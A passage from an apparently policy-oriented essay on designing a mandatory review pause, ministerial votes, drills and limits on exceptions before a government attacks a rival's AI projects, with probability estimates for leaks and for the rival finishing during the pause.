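An independent panel automatically starts a review as soon as the approver signs and reports to the legislature within 30 days. Ashley Deeks, in another of the briefs that Erskine collects, similarly recommends open reviews of AI errors, modelled on reviews of civilian casualties. The panel can establish what evidence the approver saw and whether anyone had checked it. But as Müller and colleagues observe, nobody reviewing a decision to start a war can know what would otherwise have happened. An attack may also destroy the computers that would have shown how far the rival had got.

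### Rubber-stamping

The seven ministers could go through every stage with their minds already made up. Ontario's hospitals had near-perfect compliance with little or no measurable benefit, so a complete file wouldn't prove that the ministers had deliberated.

A better test would be drills in which an exercise team plants a false premise in a realistic case and sees whether the analysts find it and whether the ministers then change their votes. A few good results wouldn't show that the analysts are reliable, because a team that misses one false premise in four would still pass ten drills in a row about 6% of the time. The drills would also need to include premises that the leader visibly wants to be true, since analysts may be less willing to report those as false.

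Drills can't reproduce the pressure of a real case, and they take up ministers' time. If ministers send deputies, the drill tests the wrong people. Even then, the analysts would get practice, as staff at the American warning centres did from routine alarms.

### Exceptions that become routine

An exception with an expiry date can still become permanent if the person who benefits from it can renew it. Under a 1976 American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents renewed the emergency over Iran, declared in November 1979, every year for more than four decades.

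In this design, one person requests an exception and a different person approves it, and the approver can't extend it. A second request within a year goes to a different approver and requires a vote in the legislature's intelligence committee. The rule should also be a statute, because the US Department of War's board can waive requirements that are not in statute, and a pause that exists only as internal policy could be waived in the same way.

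Decisions to disable a rival's AI projects will be very rare, if they happen at all, so there would be too few cases to reveal a rising rate of exceptions, and the first exception might be the only one that matters. Warning signs are more likely to appear in drills, if participants begin to ask for the twelve-hour version because it is more convenient, or in less serious cyber operations under a similar rule. A government could also avoid the rule by calling the attack something else, such as "network maintenance" or "active defence". Whether the rule applies should therefore depend on an operation's intended effects.

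### A rival who does not wait

If the rival is equally likely to finish on any day in the next two months, there is a 5% chance that it finishes during the 72-hour pause. If the period is two weeks instead, the chance is 21%. The chance that the pause leads to an attack would be smaller, because a rival that finishes still has to decide whether to use what it has built.

The government can reduce this risk without ending the pause by making backups, disconnecting important systems and preparing to retaliate. All of these steps may be approved in the first vote. They also make the rest of the pause less dangerous, just as having nuclear forces that could wait for confirmation made waiting less dangerous for the Soviet Union.

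Osonde Osoba warns in another brief that slow procedures for governing AI could weaken deterrence by lengthening the time a state needs to respond, which might encourage an enemy to strike. This is a good reason to exclude retaliation and immediate defence from the rule, but a weaker reason to allow a surprise first attack at an hour's notice, which would alarm a rival more than deter it.

Consultation also involves more people, any of whom might warn the rival. The design involves about 45 people. If each had a 2% chance of revealing the plan, as in the earlier example of a company planning an attack, there would be a 60% chance of at least one leak. The 2% rate is probably too high for three days, and at 0.2% the chance of a leak would be about 9%. A government might accept that risk, but it is serious for a plan that depends entirely on surprise, and supporters of a pause should take it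 into account.

The rival might also learn about the rule and plan around it. It could attack just after the first vote, if its spies were good enough, or keep offering talks to trigger automatic halts. The government can allow only one halt for each decision and keep the timing secret. Publishing the rule itself could still help, because a rival that believed in the 72-hour wait would have less reason to fear an attack at any moment. The rival would probably want proof, such as a lock that outside inspectors could examine, but few governments would let foreigners near the weapon.

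If a rival were a day from being ready, the government would not have time for the full procedure. It would have to use the twelve-hour version, and the analysts would spend most of those hours trying to find out whether the rival was really that close.
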